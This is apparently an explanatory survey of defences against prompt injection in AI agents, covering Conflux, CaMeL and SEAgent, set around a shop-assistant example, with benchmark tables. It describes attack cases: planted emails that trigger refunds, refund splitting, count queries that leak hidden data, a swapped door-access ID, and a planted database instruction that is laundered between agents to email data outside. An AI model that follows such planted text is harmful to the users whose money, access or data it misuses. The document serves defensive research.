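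In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for increasingly specific text and reported how many records matched. It never saw an address, but the counts revealed parts of one. The automatic measure recorded no failure because no exact value had appeared.

The shop could have the same problem if it hid staff pay from supervisors but let their assistant count employees who earn more than a given amount. A supervisor could ask about everyone in a department and then about everyone except one person. If the counts differed by one, she would know that the person left out earned more than that amount. Repeating the questions with different amounts would narrow down the person's salary.

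Banning searches on hidden fields would stop this, but it would also disable legitimate rules that use such fields to decide which records a person may see. Millstone and colleagues suggest several other defenses but tested none of them. The system could distinguish searches set by the policy from those chosen by the user, round counts, refuse to report on small groups, or limit how many related questions someone may ask.

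### Harm within the limits

An attacker may not need to exceed the $50 limit on standard refunds. An assistant that can refund 2,000 eligible orders could pay out $100,000 in calls that each comply with the limit. An agent could also split a $300 supervisor refund into six standard refunds of $50 on the same order.

To stop the splitting, the rule has to limit the total:

amount already refunded on the order + new amount ≤ $50

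The enforcement point must take the earlier amount from the shop's records, since it may be missing from the model's context. It must also check the total and record the new refund as one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both be checked against a total of $0 and both go through.

A daily cap limits the loss across all orders. If the assistant can issue no more than $2,000 in refunds a day, the attacker in the first example gets $2,000 before the payments stop. But he can use up the allowance every morning and leave honest customers without refunds. Holding further refunds for a person to review would be less disruptive than denying them, and a smaller limit for each account would make it harder for one customer to use up the allowance. Millstone and colleagues say their production system can enforce limits on accumulated actions, but the version they tested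 cannot.

The shop can also limit the information a permitted action can include. Silverlock describes an agent that compares financial records and posts a summary to a company's finance team. Its posting tool accepts only a reference to a stored result, which has fields for a status and numerical totals but none for free text. Planted instructions therefore could not make the agent include a customer's account history. The shop could likewise replace the free-text note on each refund with a choice from a short list of reasons.

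Such a limit cannot catch some harmful choices because they satisfy its rules. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attacker from persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product when several products would satisfy the user's request. A cap would also allow a $40 refund triggered by a stranger's email, because the account, the order and the amount all satisfy the rule. Only a record of whose text the model had read could distinguish that call from one the order's owner wanted.

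## Permissions that shrink when untrusted text has influenced the action

The shop's customer asked only where her parcel was, but a stranger's email in the correspondence led the model to attempt a $40 refund. A fixed limit on refunds would allow it. To refuse it, the enforcement point needs a record of whose text the model had read and a rule that uses that record.

Three designs do this in different ways. Conflux checks the permissions of everyone whose text the model has read. CaMeL fixes its plan before any model reads outside text. SEAgent blocks certain information flows between tools.

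### The Conflux rule

Conflux, the design that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose, keeps a list of authors. Whenever the model reads a text, the software adds that text's recorded authors to the list. It does the same for the sources of important details in the tool call, such as an order number taken from a document. The action goes ahead only if everyone on the list has permission for it.

Let X be the set of people on the list. With P(u, a) again meaning that u may perform a, the actions still open to the assistant are:

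Allowed(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}

Adding people to the list can only remove actions from this set. Suppose the list grows from X to Y, so that X ⊆ Y:

1. If a is in Allowed(Y), everyone in Y may perform a, and that includes everyone in X.
2. So a is also in Allowed(X), which means that Allowed(Y) ⊆ Allowed(X).

Suppose the owner asks for a refund because her kettle leaks. The model has read her message and the shop's standing instructions, which the manager wrote. In the second row of the table, it has also read the stranger's email.

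| Whose text the model has read | Who may order a standard refund on this order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, owner | Both | Allow |
| Manager, owner, stranger | Manager and owner only | Refuse |

The software doesn't check whether the email contains planted instructions or whether the model followed them. An email that says the manager has approved a refund changes nothing, because the stranger is still on the list. A customer who types that he is a supervisor is still listed under his own account, so he can't get a supervisor refund either.

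Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no safe rule that uses only the list and the recorded permissions can allow more than this one. Conflux refuses an action only when somebody on the list is not permitted to take it. The only way to allow more without weakening the protection is to make the list more precise by leaving off people who did not influence the action.

### What the theorem requires

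The main theorem is that Conflux never carries out an action if somebody who influenced it lacked permission for it at that moment. It holds under five conditions:

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the check.
2. The record names everyone whose input influenced the action, and any text derived from other texts keeps the names of all their authors.
3. The software applies the rule correctly.
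4. The software carries out exactly the action it checked, and uses the permissions in force when it does so.
5. The list has at least one name on it and no unknown authors.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the conditions. If the list names everyone who influenced the action, and the software allows the action only when everyone on the list has permission for it, then everyone who influenced an allowed action had permission. The remaining conditions ensure that every action is checked and cannot change after the check.

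Keeping an accurate record is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a supervisor copies the stranger's email into a note on the order, and the software records her as the note's only author. When the model reads the note and proposes a refund, the list contains the manager, the owner and the supervisor. All three may order a standard refund, so the software allows it, although the stranger's words caused it. To prevent this, the note has to keep the email's authors:

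authors of the email ⊆ authors of the note

Software can enforce this when the assistant makes the copy, but probably not when a supervisor retypes something she read on her phone. The coding harnesses that He, Chen and colleagues tested lost this kind of information even in routine handovers between agents.

The record can also omit someone who influenced the model without writing anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a message gateway, delivers an honest message from a trusted person, and withholds another that contradicts it. The record names the author of the delivered message, but not the attacker who chose what the model would see.

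Even with a perfect record, the theorem doesn't cover the details of a tool call, such as the amount, which a separate check handles. It also doesn't cover messages, which Conflux governs with other rules about who may see what.

The theorem is therefore conditional, and it applies to the rule, not to a finished product. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt ran Conflux on the AgentDojo tasks, but those runs only read data, so they are not evidence that Conflux stops harmful actions in practice or that it leaves an agent able to do useful work.

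### Biba's low-water-mark rule

The idea that a program should lose authority by reading comes from Biba, whose report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gave each program and each file an integrity level. A high level means that others can rely on it. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a file drops to the file's level if that is lower than its own:

new level = min(program's level, file's level)

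The program can then no longer change anything above its new level. For example, a program that has read a file from an unknown source can't alter the operating system. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say their rule has a similar structure. They note that LOMAC, a system from 2000 that brought Biba's rule to ordinary commercial computers, faced the same conflict between security and usefulness.

Conflux records the names of the people who influenced an action instead of a single trust level. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to read a courier's report. With a single level, the assistant would lose trust for every purpose. Under Conflux, it can still update the delivery status, which both the manager and the courier may do, but it can't issue a refund.

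### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second model reads outside text and extracts values the program needs, such as a delivery date, but it can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

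For the customer's question about her parcel, the program would fetch the correspondence, have the second model find the delivery date, and reply. The program would contain no refund step, and the stranger's email could not add one. If she had asked for a refund, CaMeL could still issue it after reading the email, as long as the policies allowed the values used in the refund, while Conflux would block it.

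Outside text can still supply a false value to a correct plan. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in their simulated smart home, where the owner asked the assistant to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the right plan, but an attacker had replaced the ID in the message with his own, and he got access. A policy against using IDs from messages would have stopped him, but it would also have refused the owner's request even if the message had been genuine.

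In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much of the protection comes from the plan and how much from the policies. They examined 144 pairs of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, a normal plan could contain everything the attacker needed, so the plan alone could not block the attack.

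Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL to compare it with their own system. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) each did the same with theirs.

| Rerun | Useful tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| *AgentSys*, AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 63.5% with no defence | 0% |
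| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 18 of 48 runs | About twice as many without the policy checks | None |

The security results are excellent, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks as the alternatives. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of agents without it. The policies may explain part of the disagreement, since enabling them halved the number of completed tasks in the banking test. The reruns may also have understated CaMeL's performance, because a team comparing its own system with a rival has less reason to tune the rival well. CaMeL is sensitive to its setup because someone has to describe the format of each tool's reply to the planning model in advance.

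Without the policies, CaMeL completes more tasks but lets some attacks through. In one banking task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever action the file named, so whoever had written the file could choose the action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a related design that also labels data by source and hides selected information from its planner. The paper reports only a modest loss of useful work on AgentDojo.

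CaMeL's protection also depends on tracking untrusted data correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL's code dropped the "untrusted" label from values that the second model extracted. Attacks that exploited planted data succeeded 23.1% of the time, but never when the tracking was strict. Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps, such as a value that depends on a secret but keeps its "public" label because the program skipped the line that would have changed the value.

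A fixed plan may also contain a dangerous option. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans must include branches for whatever they might find there. A fake button could lead the agent into a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation.

### When several CaMeL agents work together

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. A coordinator received the user's request, a second agent read a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere.

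The first two agents kept to their plans because their planning models never received the database's contents. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It resembles the supervisor's note, since in both cases untrusted text became trusted when it was passed on.

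Their remedy is to separate instructions from data when one agent calls another. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the software refuses any call whose instructions contain text from a tool. They tested it with five models, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents:

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models |
|---|---|
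| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Instructions and data kept separate between agents | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies in these tests, so the improvement came from protecting the plans. The models included in the averages also differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks were a fixed set, so GPT-5.5 may still need protection against attackers who adapt.

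On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for two strong models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before seeing any results. An ordinary agent could add a step if a reply showed that the task needed one, but a CaMeL agent could not unless its plan had already allowed for that step.

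### SEAgent: rules about routes between tools

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, applies mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules on every program. As the agents work on a request, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with arrows showing where information passed from one to another. Each tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or changes things, how much harm it could do and whether its output is trustworthy.

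A rule describes a forbidden route through the graph. The main rule against planted instructions has this form:

unverified outside source → … → tool that makes a sensitive change: deny

At the shop, the tool that reads customers' emails would count as an unverified outside source, and the refund tool would count as making a sensitive change. Once the assistant had read the stranger's email, SEAgent would block the refund. The block wouldn't depend on who wrote the email, so SEAgent needs a much simpler record than Conflux does. But it would also treat an email from the manager like one from the stranger, unless the shop used a separate tool to read each person's emails. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, whereas Conflux refuses when an author is unknown.

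Ji and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. On InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, they again recorded no successes against SEAgent, while 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the kind of attack. These results assume that the labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected, are right.

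They measured false positives, meaning honest tasks that SEAgent blocked, on an adapted version of API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks that use tools:

| Tools needed for the task | False positives | Correct tool use, unprotected agent | Correct tool use, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Two | 0% | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Three or more | 5.1% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

The only two false positives occurred when the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix both cases. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let through instructions planted there. The low false-positive rate probably also depends on the tasks. API-Bank's tasks may seldom require an agent to act on what an outsider has written, while several of AgentDojo's banking tasks do.

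A long conversation could accumulate so much outside text that SEAgent would block nearly everything. To avoid this, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. When a new request depends on an earlier one, another model picks the relevant entries to restore, and SEAgent also restores their arrows in the graph. With this memory switched on, correct tool use in API-Bank's original tasks averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. For tasks with two tools, the protected agent averaged 50.0% and the unprotected agent 74.4%.

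The evidence for groups of agents is thinner. Ji and colleagues worked through one attack in which an untrusted web-search agent asks another agent to unlock a door, and SEAgent blocks it. Their larger test with several agents didn't use the labels or enforce the rules, so its good completion rates don't measure false positives.

SEAgent can also ask the user about a suspicious route instead of blocking it. If the user chooses "always allow this pattern", SEAgent creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule. The tests only used rules that block the route without asking, so the results don't account for exceptions that tired users might grant.

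### Useful work that the rules refuse

All three designs refuse some honest requests because of where information came from. If the shop's assistant consults the courier's damage report before refunding a broken lamp, Conflux refuses the refund because the courier is not allowed to order refunds. Anyone who can email the shop could also block a refund by getting even a harmless message into the order's correspondence.

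The natural fix would be for the owner or the shop to lend the courier a permission for this one refund. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt designed this kind of delegation, with limits and an expiry time, but it isn't enabled when Conflux runs, so the shop would have to give couriers a standing permission, which is riskier.

A precise record reduces the number of refusals. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt applied three ways of drawing up the list to 351 invented cases, without using a language model. Of these, 208 were tasks that an agent could complete safely and 48 were open to attack.

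| Who goes on the list | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person asking | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written something | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did write something | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a task apparently counts as safe if an agent can complete it without anyone influencing an action they aren't permitted to take themselves. Refusing the refund for the broken lamp would therefore count as correct. The comparison shows the value of knowing exactly who wrote each piece of text, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary work the rule prevents.

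Another option is to let the agent mark outside text as trusted. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resembles CaMeL but can do this, a step they call endorsement. The planning model must decide whether to endorse a value before seeing it. With endorsement, the agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

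In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own bill. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack, but it couldn't pay genuine bills from a file either. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. The agent can use labels to identify a bill as coming from outside, but the user already knew that when she asked the agent to pay it.

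### The order of reading

Since each new author can only remove permissions, the order in which an assistant reads and acts affects what it can do. It can refund the leaking kettle and then read the stranger's email, but if it reads the email first, it can no longer issue the refund.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt illustrate the problem with two documents. In the shop's version, an accounts clerk has written a list of unpaid invoices and may send payment demands. A warehouse clerk has written a list of missing stock and may order from suppliers. Neither may do the other's job. The manager, who may do both, asks the assistant to send the demands and order the stock.

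| How the assistant proceeds | Payment demands | Stock order |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both lists, then acts | Refused | Refused |
| Reads the invoices and sends the demands, then reads the stock list and orders | Allowed | Refused |
| Does each job in a separate branch, with only the list it needs | Allowed | Allowed |

Taking the jobs in turn isn't enough under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's own rule, though they say it is when neither action needs the other person's document. The accounts clerk is still on the list when the assistant tries to order stock, and he isn't allowed to order stock. The second job has to run in a branch that has never read his document, which their planning method also allows. The instructions for that branch must come from the manager's request, because anything the assistant wrote after reading the invoices would carry the clerk's name.

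Their planning method searches for a sequence of reads and actions that keeps every step within the rule, with as few authors and branches as possible. So far it works on small formal models. They leave open whether a language model could plan this way, or recover after a refusal without losing track of its task. Planning also can't help when a single action needs both documents. If the manager wants to order only the stock that the unpaid invoices would cover, the purchase depends on both clerks' lists, and Conflux refuses it in any sequence.
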